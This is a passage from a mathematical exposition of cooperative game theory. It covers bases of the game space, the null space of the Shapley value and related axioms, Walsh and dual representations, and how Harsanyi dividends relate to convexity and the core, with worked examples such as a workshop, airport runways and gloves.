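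The Banzhaf value, a second payoff rule, can also help tell these games apart. It gives the players 6.75, 3.75 and 0.75 in the workshop and the second game, but 5.75, 2.75 and −0.25 in the third. With three players, the Banzhaf and Shapley values differ only in the share of d(123) they give each player, so comparing them reveals d(123) but no other dividend.

### Other ways to describe the null space

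Faigle and Grabisch credit the basis of games z_T to Dragan, and obtain it as a special case of a recipe for any linear payoff rule. They start with games whose payoffs form a basis for all the payoff lists the rule can produce, add further games to complete a basis of the whole space, and then subtract from each added game the combination of the starting games that has the same payoffs. For the Shapley value, starting with u_1, …, u_n and adding the remaining unanimity games gives Dragan's basis. For the Banzhaf value, the same starting and added games give u_123 − ¼(u_1 + u_2 + u_3) in place of z_123. The recipe also covers rules that cannot produce every list of payoffs. For example, equal division pays everyone the same, so its payoffs have one dimension. With three players, the space of games has seven dimensions, so the null space of equal division has six.

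In *A new basis and the Shapley value*, Yokote, Funaki and Kamijo (2016) use commander games instead. The commander game of T is worth 1 to a coalition that contains exactly one member of T, and 0 to any other coalition. It resembles a team in which one commander gets things done but two block each other. When T contains only player i, the commander game is u_i.

If T has at least two members, its commander game is in the null space. Players outside T are null players, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they share the grand coalition's worth equally, and that worth is 0 because the grand coalition contains more than one member of T. The same argument applies to any game in which a coalition's worth depends only on how many members of T it contains, provided that the worth is 0 when it contains all of them.

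This also covers a third basis, from Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization*. In the game u_T, each member has a veto, since nothing happens without them. Suppose that we pick a member at random and remove their veto, so that the others can succeed without them. Subtracting the average of the resulting games from u_T gives a game that is worth −1/|T| to any coalition with all but one of the members, and 0 to the rest. For pairs, the three bases are the same except for scale. For T = {1, 2, 3}, they differ:

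| Members of T present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan's game, z_T | 0 | −1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Commander game | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto-removal game | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

Together with u_1, u_2 and u_3, each set is a basis of the whole space, and the workshop has these coordinates:

| Basis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan | 20/3 | 11/3 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
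| Commander | 20/3 | 11/3 | 2/3 | −5/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Veto removal | 20/3 | 11/3 | 2/3 | 11/3 | 5/3 | −1/3 | −1 |

In any basis made up of u_1, …, u_n and null-space games, the coefficients of u_1, …, u_n are the players' Shapley values, because the null-space games contribute nothing to the payoffs. Yokote and colleagues present this as a property of their own basis, which is one such basis. Dragan's basis is the most convenient for calculation, since the remaining coefficients are the dividends themselves. In the veto-removal basis, each dividend is shared equally among all subsets of a given size, so the pair {1, 2} gets its own dividend of 4 plus a third of d(123). Commander games are attractive mainly because they lead to a simple axiom.

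### From null-space games to axioms

Any game in the null space describes a change in worths that does not affect any player's Shapley value. We can also start by choosing which changes in worths should not affect payoffs. If these include a basis of the null space, this choice nearly determines the payoff rule.

Yokote (2013), in *Strong Addition Invariance and axiomatization of the weighted Shapley value*, requires that adding any multiple of the commander game of a coalition T with two or more members to a game change nobody's payoff. This addition affects all members of T alike and all outsiders alike. It doesn't change what T as a whole adds to any group of outsiders, because the commander game is worth 0 for any coalition containing all of T or none of it. Yokote therefore argues that T's total payoff should stay the same, and that each player's payoff should too if the payoffs still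 add up to v(N).

Yokote proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and gives v(i) to any player i who adds exactly v(i) to every coalition. In *A decomposition of the space of TU-games using addition and transfer invariance*, Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013) show that the second axiom can be weakened to require only that each player i receives v(i) in an additive game. To prove this, we write the game as an additive game plus commander games, remove the commander games by invariance, and read off the payoffs from the additive game. The axioms do not include efficiency, symmetry or additivity.

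Like additivity and strong monotonicity, Yokote's invariance axiom rules out proportional sharing. Adding the commander game of {1, 2} to the workshop game raises what players 1 and 2 earn alone to 5 and 3, so proportional sharing would change their payoffs from 7.33 and 3.67 to 6.88 and 4.13.

Béal and colleagues also study two other invariance axioms. Under addition invariance, payoffs stay the same if all coalitions of one size, other than the grand coalition, gain or lose the same amount. The change from the workshop to the third game is an example. Under transfer invariance, moving worth from one coalition to another of the same size does not affect players who belong to both. Equal division satisfies both axioms too, so they single out the Shapley value only when combined with the axiom about players who always add v(i).

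Small changes to the invariance axiom produce other rules. Yokote shows that the axiom leads to the weighted Shapley value if we modify the commander game so that a coalition whose only member from T is player i is worth that player's weight w_i instead of 1. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Decomposition of the space of TU-games*, extend transfer invariance to coalitions of different sizes and obtain the Banzhaf value. For example, if player 1's solo earnings in the workshop rise from 4 to 5 and the worth of {1, 2} falls from 10 to 9, player 1's Banzhaf value stays at 6.75, but the Shapley value rises by 1/6. The choice between the two rules can therefore depend on whether a unit earned alone should count for more than a unit earned in a pair.

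### Who works well with whom

Kleinberg and Weiss's solution is less direct than the explicit bases above, but unlike them, it shows how the null space splits into parts that stay the same when we rename the players. Faigle and Grabisch find the method somewhat tedious. Kiang uses a related split of the whole space of games into three parts, including one that every symmetric linear rule sends to zero. A rule is symmetric if renaming the players only renames the payoffs.

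We can find the size of this part without the theory of symmetry groups. A symmetric linear rule can distinguish coalitions only by their size and by whether they contain the player whose payoff it gives. For each size, player i's payoff therefore depends only on the total worth of the coalitions that contain i and the total worth of those that do not. With ten players, we can calculate all these totals from 91 numbers, which are one total per player for each size from 1 to 9, plus v(N). The other 932 of the 1,023 dimensions affect no payoff under any such rule. For the Security Council games with two kinds of interchangeable members, Kiang's formulas imply that 36 of the 65 dimensions have no effect.

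With three players, this part contains only the zero game. With four, it has two dimensions, which come from different ways of pairing up the players. Suppose four tennis players earn money only in doubles teams. In one game, the good teams are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and each team earns 1, so the game is u_12 + u_34. In another game, the good teams are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, which gives u_13 + u_24. In both games, a player alone earns nothing, any three players earn 1, and all four earn 2.

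The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give every player 1/2 in either game, and every other symmetric linear rule also gives the same payoffs in both. Player 1 therefore cannot tell from the payoffs whether to team up with player 2 or player 3, even knowing what each player earns alone and what every group larger than a pair earns. That requires observing what the pairs earn.

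## What other bases are there, and when is another one better?

To describe a game with Harsanyi dividends, we start with nobody present and record what each larger group adds. Other lists of numbers describe the game just as completely, and some are much shorter for particular games. Faigle and Grabisch show that finding such a list amounts to finding a basis.

### Every encoding has a basis

A transform is a rule that turns the list of worths into another list of the same length, respects addition and scaling, and loses no information. The Möbius formula, which turns worths into dividends, is one example. Every basis gives a transform, since we can replace a game's worths by its coordinates in that basis. Conversely, Faigle and Grabisch's lemma shows that every transform comes from exactly one basis. The basis game for a coalition T is the one whose transformed list has a 1 in position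 T and 0 everywhere else.

For players 1 and 2 of the workshop, without player 3, we could record three numbers: what player 1 adds to player 2, v(12) − v(2) = 8; what player 2 adds to player 1, v(12) − v(1) = 6; and what they earn together, v(12) = 10. We can recover the worths from these numbers by subtraction, so this is a transform. In the basis game for the third number, the three numbers are (0, 0, 1). The players earn 1 together, but neither adds anything to the other, so each must also earn 1 alone.

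The two players' Shapley values and v(12) would not encode a two-player game. The Shapley values always sum to v(12), and we could not recover v(1) from these three numbers.

Faigle and Grabisch acknowledge that the lemma is elementary linear algebra, but they know of no earlier use of it in game theory. It is useful because researchers in several fields had already defined transforms for their own purposes, and the lemma gives a basis for each one. *Bases and transforms of set functions* (Grabisch, 2015) lists eight transforms with their bases.

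### When one member is enough

The game in which players 1 and 2 each earn 1 alone and still earn 1 together belongs to a second family. For each non-empty coalition T, let

m_T(S) = 1 if S contains at least one member of T, and m_T(S) = 0 otherwise.

To have worth 1, a coalition S must contain every member of T in a unanimity game, but only one in m_T. Grabisch calls the games m_T conjugate unanimity games. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (Dubey, 2024) calls them MM-games, because the worth of S depends only on whether S meets T or misses it.

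To see that they form a basis, we can return to the game of losses, in which S is worth what the group loses if S leaves. Game theorists call this the dual of v. The dual of u_T is m_T, because the group loses the 1 as soon as any member of T leaves. Taking the dual respects addition and scaling, and doing it twice gives back the original game. We can therefore write the dual of v as a weighted sum of unanimity games and take the dual of both sides, which gives v as a sum of the games m_T with the same weights. For the workshop, the dividends of the losses were 9, 5 and 1 for the single players, −3, −1 and 1 for the pairs, and −1 for all three, so

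v = 9m_1 + 5m_2 + m_3 − 3m_12 − m_13 + m_23 − m_123.

The coalition {1} meets every coalition in this sum except {2}, {3} and {2, 3}, so the sum gives it 9 − 3 − 1 − 1 = 4, as required.

The dual basis needs seven terms for the workshop, and the unanimity basis needs five. For shared costs it is often the other way round. Suppose that three planes need runways costing 1, 3 and 6 million euros. A runway that is long enough for one plane also serves any plane that needs less, so a coalition's cost is the highest cost among its members. We can split the runway into three stretches. The first costs 1 and all three planes use it, the second costs another 2 and planes 2 and 3 use it, and the last costs another 3 and only plane 3 uses it. Hence

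c = m_123 + 2m_23 + 3m_3.

In the unanimity basis the same game is

c = u_1 + 3u_2 + 6u_3 − u_12 − u_13 − 3u_23 + u_123,

with no zero dividends at all. The size of each dividend is the lowest cost in the coalition, which is the cost of the stretches that all its members use, and the sign is plus for coalitions of odd size and minus for those of even size. This pattern continues with more planes. Ten planes with ten different runway costs need 10 terms in the dual basis and 1,023 in the unanimity basis.

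### Games as shared facilities

Dubey shows that every game has a description like that of the runway. Each player must use certain facilities, and each facility has a fixed cost regardless of which players use it. The worth of a coalition is the total cost of the facilities that its members use. To cover every game, we have to allow negative costs, which are payments to the users. The costs are the game's coefficients in the dual basis, so the description is unique apart from harmless changes such as splitting one facility into two with the same users.

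Dubey's fairness argument starts with a single facility. People who don't use it should pay nothing. Its cost is the same whoever uses it, so nothing distinguishes one user from another, and they should pay equal shares. On the runway, plane 1 pays a third of the first stretch, or 0.33 million. Plane 2 pays 0.33 + 1 = 1.33 million, and plane 3 pays 0.33 + 1 + 3 = 4.33 million. These are the Shapley values, and equal sharing gives the Shapley value in every other game too. Dubey reports that students, actors, businessmen and others who knew no game theory always gave this answer when asked, but doesn't report how many people took part.

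The argument is more convincing for the runway than for the workshop. The workshop's description has four facilities that pay 9, 5, 1 and 1 and three that cost 3, 1 and 1. Equal sharing gives player 1 the correct amount, 9 − 3/2 − 1/2 − 1/3 = 20/3, but nobody in the workshop ever used such facilities. To apply the result there, we must assume that two situations with the same worths deserve the same division, however those worths came about. Someone who thinks player 1 deserves more for having trained for ten years will reject this assumption. Dubey states it openly and finds it in Shapley's 1951 working paper, where it is the first axiom. It disappeared from the published version because by then a "game" simply meant the function v.

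### Presence as plus one, absence as minus one

The Walsh basis uses −1 for an absent player, instead of the 0 used in the bases so far. For each coalition T, the function χ_T(S) is a product with one factor for each member of T, which is +1 if the member is in S and −1 if not. For T = {1, 2}, the product is +1 if both players are present or both are absent, and −1 if exactly one is present. For the empty coalition, the product has no factors, so χ_∅ is 1 everywhere.

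These functions are not 0 at the empty coalition, so they are not games. For now we work in the slightly larger space of all functions on coalitions, which has 2^n dimensions. Computer scientists often use the same functions with some signs reversed and call the list of coefficients the Fourier transform.

The advantage of this basis is that its members are orthogonal. If we multiply the worths of two different members, χ_R and χ_T, coalition by coalition and add the products, we get zero. To prove this, we choose a player i who belongs to just one of R and T, and pair each coalition without i with the same coalition plus i. When i joins, one function changes sign and the other does not, so the two products cancel. Unanimity games aren't orthogonal. For example, u_1 and u_2 are both 1 at {1, 2}, and no other coalition gives a negative product to cancel that one.

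Because the functions are perpendicular, we can find each coefficient separately by multiplying v by χ_T and averaging over all coalitions, including the empty one. For the workshop, the coefficient for the empty coalition is 4.375, which is the average worth. The coefficients are 3.375, 1.875 and 0.375 for players 1, 2 and 3, and 0.875, 0.375 and −0.125 for the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The coefficient for all three players is −0.125.

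Averaging also helps when the worths are noisy. With ten players and independent errors of the same size in each worth, the error in a Walsh coefficient is typically 32 times smaller than the error in a single worth, while the error in the dividend of all ten players is typically 32 times larger. However, calculating a Walsh coefficient requires the worth of every coalition, while the dividend of a pair requires only three worths.

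### The best additive description

Suppose we want to predict a coalition's worth by adding up one number for each member, plus a constant. The prediction with the smallest average squared error over all coalitions keeps the Walsh coefficients of the empty coalition and the single players unchanged and drops the others. This is because the Walsh functions are perpendicular and have the same length, so the average squared error equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients.

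When player i joins, χ_i rises from −1 to +1, so the prediction rises by twice player i's coefficient. For the workshop, these increases are 6.75, 3.75 and 0.75, which are the Banzhaf values. Hammer and Holzman prove this in general, in a different way, in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*. They show that the best fit has the same average worth as the game and the same average marginal contribution for each player, which is the player's Banzhaf value.

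The constant is −1.25, so the fit predicts that the empty coalition loses 125 euros a week. The table compares the fit with the additive game given by the Shapley values and with the game that keeps only the single-player dividends.

| Coalition | Worth | Walsh fit | Shapley values added up | Single-player dividends only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.67 | 4 |
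| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 9.25 | 10.33 | 6 |
| 13 | 6 | 6.25 | 7.33 | 4 |
| 23 | 2 | 3.25 | 4.33 | 2 |
| 123 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 7.5 | 17.7 | 45 |

Hammer and Holzman see their result as a new justification for using the Banzhaf value to measure voting power. It is a good justification if the aim is to predict the result of a vote in which every combination of supporters is equally likely. For dividing money, the fit must give 0 to the empty coalition and exactly v(N) to all the players together. They show that, with these two conditions and equal weights, the best payoffs are the Banzhaf values, all shifted by the same amount. In the workshop, the Banzhaf values add up to 11.25, so each is reduced by 1/12, and the result happens to be the Shapley value.

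This coincidence ends when there is a fourth player. If somebody who contributes nothing joins the workshop, the excess of 0.25 is divided by four, and the newcomer has to pay the others about 6 euros a week. Hammer and Holzman call this a serious drawback.

We can remove it by giving different weights to the squared errors. The Shapley value minimises

Σ_S μ(S) · (v(S) − x(S))², with μ(S) = 1 / C(n − 2, |S| − 1),

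where x(S) is the total payoff of the members of S, the sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the grand coalition, and the payoffs must add up to v(N). Faigle and Grabisch credit this result to Charnes and colleagues, although their own paper prints the weight upside down. With three players the weights are all 1, which explains the coincidence. With ten players, a single player or a group of nine has weight 1, while a group of five has weight 1/70. There are 252 groups of five and only ten single players, so under equal weights the groups of five count for 25 times as much in total. Under the Shapley weights they count for about a third as much.

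If the best fit is unique, any weights that depend only on a coalition's size give an efficient, symmetric and additive rule. By Shapley's theorem, the Shapley value is the only such rule that always gives null players nothing. So the reason to choose these particular weights is again the null player axiom.

Faigle and Grabisch also prove that every linear payoff rule solves some least-squares problem. To prove this, we take the rule's own payoffs as the target and look for the payoffs nearest to them. So being a "best approximation" is not by itself a reason to prefer a rule.

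### How two players interact in a typical group

The dividend of players 1 and 2 measures what they gain from each other when no other players are present. Their coefficient in the dual basis measures this gain when all the other players are present, with the sign reversed. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, study two indices that average the gain over every possible set of other players present.

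For a pair i and j and a group T of other players, the joint effect is

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

In the workshop there is only one other player, so each pair has two joint effects to average.

| Pair | Without the third player (dividend) | With the third player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 23 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The average for players 2 and 3 is negative because they compete for player 1's time. Their dividend of 0 does not show this competition. In the glove game, the average for the two owners of right gloves is also −0.5, which shows that they are substitutes.

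For larger coalitions the joint effect is the same alternating sum as in the Möbius formula, with the members of T present throughout. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every possible group T the same weight. The Shapley interaction index first gives every size of T the same weight and then divides it equally among the groups of that size. In terms of dividends they are

I_B(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} d(T) / 2^(|T|−|S|) and I_Sh(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} d(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1).

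If S is a single player, these are the formulas for the Banzhaf and Shapley values. With three players, the two indices agree for every pair. They differ for a project that earns 1 only if all four of its players join. Any two of these players affect each other's contributions only when the other two have both joined. The other two can form four groups, including the empty one, and the Banzhaf index weights each group equally, so it is 1/4. Those groups have three possible sizes, and the Shapley index weights each size equally, so it is 1/3.

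All these numbers can be computed from the multilinear extension. For the workshop it was f = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃, where x_i is the probability that player i takes part. Differentiating with respect to x₁ and then x₂ gives 4 − x₃. This is 4 if player 3 stays away, 3 if player 3 comes, and 3.5 if x₃ = 1/2. Grabisch and colleagues prove that, in general, the dividend is the derivative with all probabilities at 0, the Banzhaf index is the derivative with all of them at 1/2, and the Shapley index is the average of the derivative as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1.

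Both lists of indices are transforms if we include an entry for the empty coalition, so each determines the game completely. The Banzhaf index of T is its Walsh coefficient multiplied by 2^|T|, so its basis consists of rescaled Walsh functions. The basis for the Shapley index is much less natural. Its function for a pair is 1/6 if both members are present or both are absent, and −1/3 if only one is present. For larger coalitions, the values come from the Bernoulli numbers, which also appear in formulas for sums of powers. The Shapley indices are helpful for seeing who works well with whom, but rebuilding the worths from them by hand is tedious.

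### One component game for each player

A different kind of decomposition splits a game by player instead of by coalition. Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, picture the coalitions as the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Each edge corresponds to one player joining a coalition, and the change in worth along it is that player's marginal contribution.

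For player 1 of the workshop, we keep the amounts 4, 8, 6 and 9 on the four edges where player 1 joins and write 0 on the other eight. No game v_1 has a worth that changes by exactly these numbers, because the changes would have to add up to the same total along every route from the empty to the grand coalition. Here the total is 4 if player 1 joins first and 9 if player 1 joins last. Stern and Tettenhorst therefore choose the game whose changes along the twelve edges are closest to these numbers by least squares. This uses the Hodge decomposition of a graph, which splits any numbers on the edges into the changes of some function on the corners and a perpendicular remainder.

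They prove that the component games add up to v, that a null player's component is zero, and that the grand coalition's worth in player i's component is i's Shapley value. The first three columns of amounts below give the workshop's components. The last three come from a simpler method, in which we split each coalition's dividend equally among its members.

| Coalition | Hodge, player 1 | Hodge, player 2 | Hodge, player 3 | Dividends, player 1 | Dividends, player 2 | Dividends, player 3 |
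|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.42 | −0.96 | −0.46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.96 | 2.92 | 0.04 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.46 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 6.38 | 3.88 | −0.25 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 | 5.88 | −0.75 | 0.88 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 23 | −1.25 | 2.88 | 0.38 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 123 | 6.67 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 3.67 | 0.67 |

The split by dividends is easier to interpret because absent players receive 0 and those present receive their Shapley values in the game played only among themselves. In the Hodge split, when player 1 works alone, player 1 receives 5.42 and the absent players 2 and 3 together receive −1.42. The split by dividends also has every property in Stern and Tettenhorst's theorem, including symmetry and linearity, so only the least-squares condition singles out the Hodge components.

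The Hodge decomposition does with Walsh coefficients what the simpler split does with dividends. χ_T changes sign when a member of T joins a coalition and stays the same when anyone else joins. The members of T are therefore equally responsible for the changes in χ_T, and the decomposition divides the Walsh coefficient of T equally among them. It then adds a constant to each component so that the empty coalition is worth 0.

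A basis consists of 2^n − 1 fixed games. Each split instead has n components, which we calculate separately for each game and always add with weight 1, so neither split is a basis.

### Short in one basis and long in another

A game is sparse if most of its coefficients are zero. The table counts the nonzero coefficients of four three-player games. In the last game, three people each control a switch for the same lamp. A coalition is worth 1 if the lamp is on after each member flips their switch, which happens when the coalition has an odd number of members.

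| Game | Games e_T (worths) | Unanimity | Dual | Walsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Players 1 and 2 needed, u_12 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Runway | 7 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Lamp | 4 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The differences grow quickly with the number of players. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) points out that a condition requiring d things at once has 2^d nonzero Fourier coefficients, so a project that needs ten people takes 1,024 Walsh terms but only one unanimity game. In *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (2020), Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues use several such bases for the same reason, and argue that they suit goods that are substitutes or complements. *Discrete Signal Processing with Set Functions* (2020) goes further. It develops a theory with several kinds of Fourier transform for functions on subsets,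 and treats the unanimity games as a Fourier basis in their own right.

Any nonzero game is a single term in some basis. For example, the three-voter majority game has four nonzero dividends, but it can replace u_123 in the unanimity basis. The result is still a basis because the majority game's dividend for {1, 2, 3} is −2, not 0, so the triangular argument still works. *Several bases of a game space* (Yokote and Funaki, 2015) builds whole bases from games in which a coalition earns something if it includes a given number of T's members. These games lie between the commander games and the unanimity games. Calling one game sparse therefore means little unless we chose the basis before looking at the game. It means more to say that a whole class of games is sparse in the same basis, as the runway games are in the dual basis.

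How close two games are also depends on which inner product we choose. If we drop the workshop's last dividend, −1, only the grand coalition's worth changes, from 11 to 12, so the sum of squared errors is 1. If we drop its last Walsh coefficient instead, all eight worths change, including that of the empty coalition, but each by only 0.125, so the sum is 0.125. But under Feys's inner product, which makes the unanimity games perpendicular, dropping the dividend gives the best approximation without a three-player term, and the nearest additive game adds up the solo earnings of 4, 2 and 0.

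The same choice affects how additive the workshop seems. The best fit with a constant and one number per player accounts for 94% of the variance in worth between coalitions, but the single players' squared dividends add up to 20 out of a total of 41, or 49%. Two different bases can also give the same distances between games. The Walsh functions are perpendicular to one another when we include the empty coalition and weight all worths equally, and so are the games e_T. Distances are therefore the same in both bases, even though the lamp has a short expansion in one and a longer expansion in the other.

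## What do the dividends show about convexity and the core?

A payoff rule divides what the players earn together, but some of them may be able to earn more by leaving. This depends on how a coalition's worth grows as players join it. Four properties describe this growth, and each is a condition on sums of dividends.

| Property | In worths | In dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Every coalition earns the sum of what its members earn alone | Every coalition of two or more has dividend 0 |
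| Monotone | No coalition's worth falls when a player joins | For each i and each S containing i, the dividends of coalitions inside S that contain i add up to at least 0 |
| Superadditive | Two coalitions with no common member never lose by merging | For each such A and B, the dividends of coalitions inside A ∪ B with members from both add up to at least 0 |
| Convex | A player never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it | For each pair i, j and each S containing both, the dividends of coalitions inside S that contain i and j add up to at least 0 |

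To derive the last condition, let i and j be two players outside a coalition S. If j has already joined S, i's arrival brings in the same dividends as it would without j, plus those of the coalitions that contain both i and j. Hence

[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] = Σ d(R), summed over all R with {i, j} ⊆ R ⊆ S ∪ {i, j}.

The left side is the joint effect of i and j when S is present. The game is convex exactly when this effect is never negative, since that means i's contribution never falls as other players join one at a time. Abe and Nakada (2018) prove this equivalence in *Generalized Potentials, Value, and Core*. They also write out the six conditions for three players, which require each pair's dividend to be at least 0 both on its own and after adding d(123).

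For the workshop, the pairs' dividends are 4, 2 and 0, and adding d(123) = −1 gives 3, 1 and −1. The workshop therefore fails only the condition for players 2 and 3 when player 1 is present. The van adds 2 to what player 1 earns alone, but only 1 to what players 1 and 2 earn together. The workshop is still monotone and superadditive. For example, when player 3 joins players 1 and 2, the gain from merging is d(13) + d(23) + d(123) = 1.

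### Divisions that no group can improve on

The core of a game is the set of divisions of v(N) that give every coalition at least its worth. The division (4, 6, 1) is not in the workshop's core, because players 1 and 3 together receive 5 but could earn 6 without player 2.

Players 1 and 2 together must receive at least 10 of the 11, so player 3 can receive at most 1. Player 2 can likewise receive at most 5. Since player 2 must also receive at least 2 and player 3 at least 0, the core is a parallelogram with corners (9, 2, 0), (8, 2, 1), (6, 5, 0) and (5, 5, 1). The Shapley value, (6.67, 3.67, 0.67), lies inside it. Shapley proved in 1971 that every convex game has a non-empty core that contains the Shapley value. Convexity is not necessary for either property, since the workshop has both without being convex.

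We can find the exact condition by splitting up what a coalition S receives under the Shapley value. Its members receive the whole dividend of every coalition inside S, which comes to v(S). Anything else comes from coalitions that also include outsiders. The Shapley value is therefore in the core exactly when, for every S,

Σ d(T) · |T ∩ S| / |T| ≥ 0, summed over all T that are not inside S.

Abe and Nakada prove this too. Together, players 1 and 2 receive half of d(13), half of d(23) and two thirds of d(123) on top of what they would have without player 3. This margin is 1 + 0 − 2/3 = 1/3, or 33 euros a week, and every other coalition has a larger one.

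The glove game u_13 + u_23 − u_123 fails this test. For players 1 and 3, the sum is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. The Shapley value gives them 5/6 together, but they could sell a pair of gloves for 1. The core contains only one division, which gives everything to player 3, who owns the only left glove.

The three-voter majority game has an empty core. Each pair can demand 1, and adding the three demands counts each player twice, so the players would need to share at least 3/2. Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently generalised this argument in the 1960s. Give each coalition other than N a non-negative weight, so that the weights of the coalitions containing any one player add up to 1. The core is non-empty exactly when, for every such choice of weights, the weighted sum of worths is at most v(N). Games that satisfy this are called balanced. For a superadditive three-player game, Dehez needs only one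 inequality, v(12) + v(13) + v(23) ≤ 2v(123). In dividends it is

d(12) + d(13) + d(23) + 2d(123) ≥ 0.

The left side is 4 for the workshop, 0 for the gloves and −1 for majority voting.

Average convexity, a weaker condition than convexity, also guarantees that the Shapley value is in the core. Abe and Nakada credit this result to Inarra and Usategui (1993) and to Izawa and Takahashi (1998). A game is average convex if, whenever S is inside T, the individual contributions of S's members to T sum to at least as much as their individual contributions to S. The workshop only just satisfies this condition. Players 1 and 2 add 8 and 6 to their own pair. When the van joins, they add 9 and 5 to the group of three, so the total is 14 both times.

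### When no dividend is negative

Positive games are convex because each convexity condition requires a sum of dividends to be non-negative, and a positive game has no negative dividends. The dividends of single players do not appear in these sums, so the argument also covers games in which only single players have negative dividends. Dehez calls a game almost positive if all its coalitions of two or more players have non-negative dividends.

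In an almost positive game, every way of splitting the dividends gives a division in the core. The members of a coalition S receive all the dividends of coalitions inside S, which add up to v(S), and their shares of the other dividends cannot be negative. The Harsanyi set, which is the set of all such divisions, is therefore contained in the core. The core is contained in the Harsanyi set for every game, so the two sets are equal here. Dehez reports that Hammer, Peled and Sorensen proved that they are equal only for almost positive games.

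This gives the core a simple shape. Each dividend contributes the set of all ways to divide it among its coalition's members, which is a line segment for a pair, a triangle for three players and a tetrahedron for four. The core consists of all sums of one point from each set. For the weekend stall, w = u_1 + u_2 + 3u_3 + 2u_23, only the dividend of 2 shared by players 2 and 3 can be split, so the core is a line segment. Player 1 receives 1, player 2 receives 1 plus any share of that dividend, and player 3 receives 3 plus the rest of it.

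Every game is a difference between two positive games, and therefore between two convex games. The workshop game is 4u_1 + 2u_2 + 4u_12 + 2u_13 minus u_123. Dehez notes that the Harsanyi set consists of all differences between a division in the core of the positive part and one in the core of the part subtracted. In the workshop, we divide 12 in a way that is stable for the positive part, then take back 1 from the players in any proportions. The result need not be stable in the workshop itself. For example, (10, 1, 0) gives player 2 only 1, although player 2 earns 2 alone.

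### Four nested sets of payoffs

Two more sets lie between the core and the Harsanyi set. The Weber set contains the payoffs from every order of arrival and all averages of them. The Shapley set contains all weighted Shapley values, including the limits reached as some weights shrink to zero. For superadditive games, Dehez gives the chain

core ⊆ Shapley set ⊆ Weber set ⊆ Harsanyi set.

In the workshop, the two orders in which player 1 arrives first give (4, 6, 1) and (4, 5, 2), and both are outside the core. Conversely, no order of arrival gives the core's corner (5, 5, 1), but a limit of weighted Shapley values does. If player 3's weight grows without bound while players 1 and 2 keep weights 1 and 3, player 3 almost always arrives last and receives 1. Players 1 and 2 split their joint dividend of 4 into 1 and 3, which brings each to 5. By area, the workshop's core is about 55% of the Weber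 set and 21% of the Harsanyi set.

In a convex game, every order of arrival gives a division in the core, and the core, the Shapley set and the Weber set are the same. The Harsanyi set can still be larger, and all four sets coincide only if the game is almost positive. Suppose that in a three-player game each coalition is worth one less than its number of members, so that pairs earn 1 and all three players together earn 2. Each pair then has a dividend of 1, and the whole group has a dividend of −1. The game is convex because each pair's dividend is nonnegative, and so is its sum with the whole group's dividend (1 − 1 = 0). But if player 1 takes the dividends of both pairs that include player 1, while player 2 takes d(23) and the whole group's −1, the payoffs are (2, 0, 0). This division is outside the core, since players 2 and 3 could leave and earn 1 together.

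A larger weight can reduce a player's weighted Shapley value, as it did in the glove game. Dehez reports a proof by Monderer, Samet and Shapley that this can happen if and only if the game is not convex.

### Shares that fall as coalitions grow

A natural restriction on how dividends are split is that a player's share of a coalition's dividend must not rise when the coalition gets larger. Dehez shows that for three players, the divisions produced by such monotone shares form the core exactly when the game is convex, but that this is false for four players. Billot and Thisse had claimed in 2005 that the equivalence holds in general.

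To see why it works for three, let a and b be the shares of d(13) and d(23) that go to players 1 and 2 respectively, and let p and q be their shares of d(123). Beyond v(12), the two players receive

a·d(13) + b·d(23) + (p + q)·d(123).

Because the shares are monotone, a ≥ p and b ≥ q, and in a convex game the pairs' dividends are non-negative. The sum is therefore at least p·[d(13) + d(123)] + q·[d(23) + d(123)], and convexity makes both brackets non-negative. The same method shows that each player receives at least what they would earn alone.

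With four players, coalitions of three can have negative dividends, and a smaller share of a negative dividend is better for the player, so the inequality no longer follows. Dehez's counterexample is again the game in which a coalition is worth one less than its size. With four players, its dividends are 1 for pairs, −1 for coalitions of three and 1 for the coalition of all four. Dehez gives monotone shares that lead to payoffs of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.1. Players 1, 2 and 3 receive 1.9 together, but could earn 2 without player 4. Their shares of the dividends of coalitions that include player 4 are 0.9 from the pairs, −1.6 from the coalitions of three and 0.6 from the coalition of all four, which add up to −0.1.

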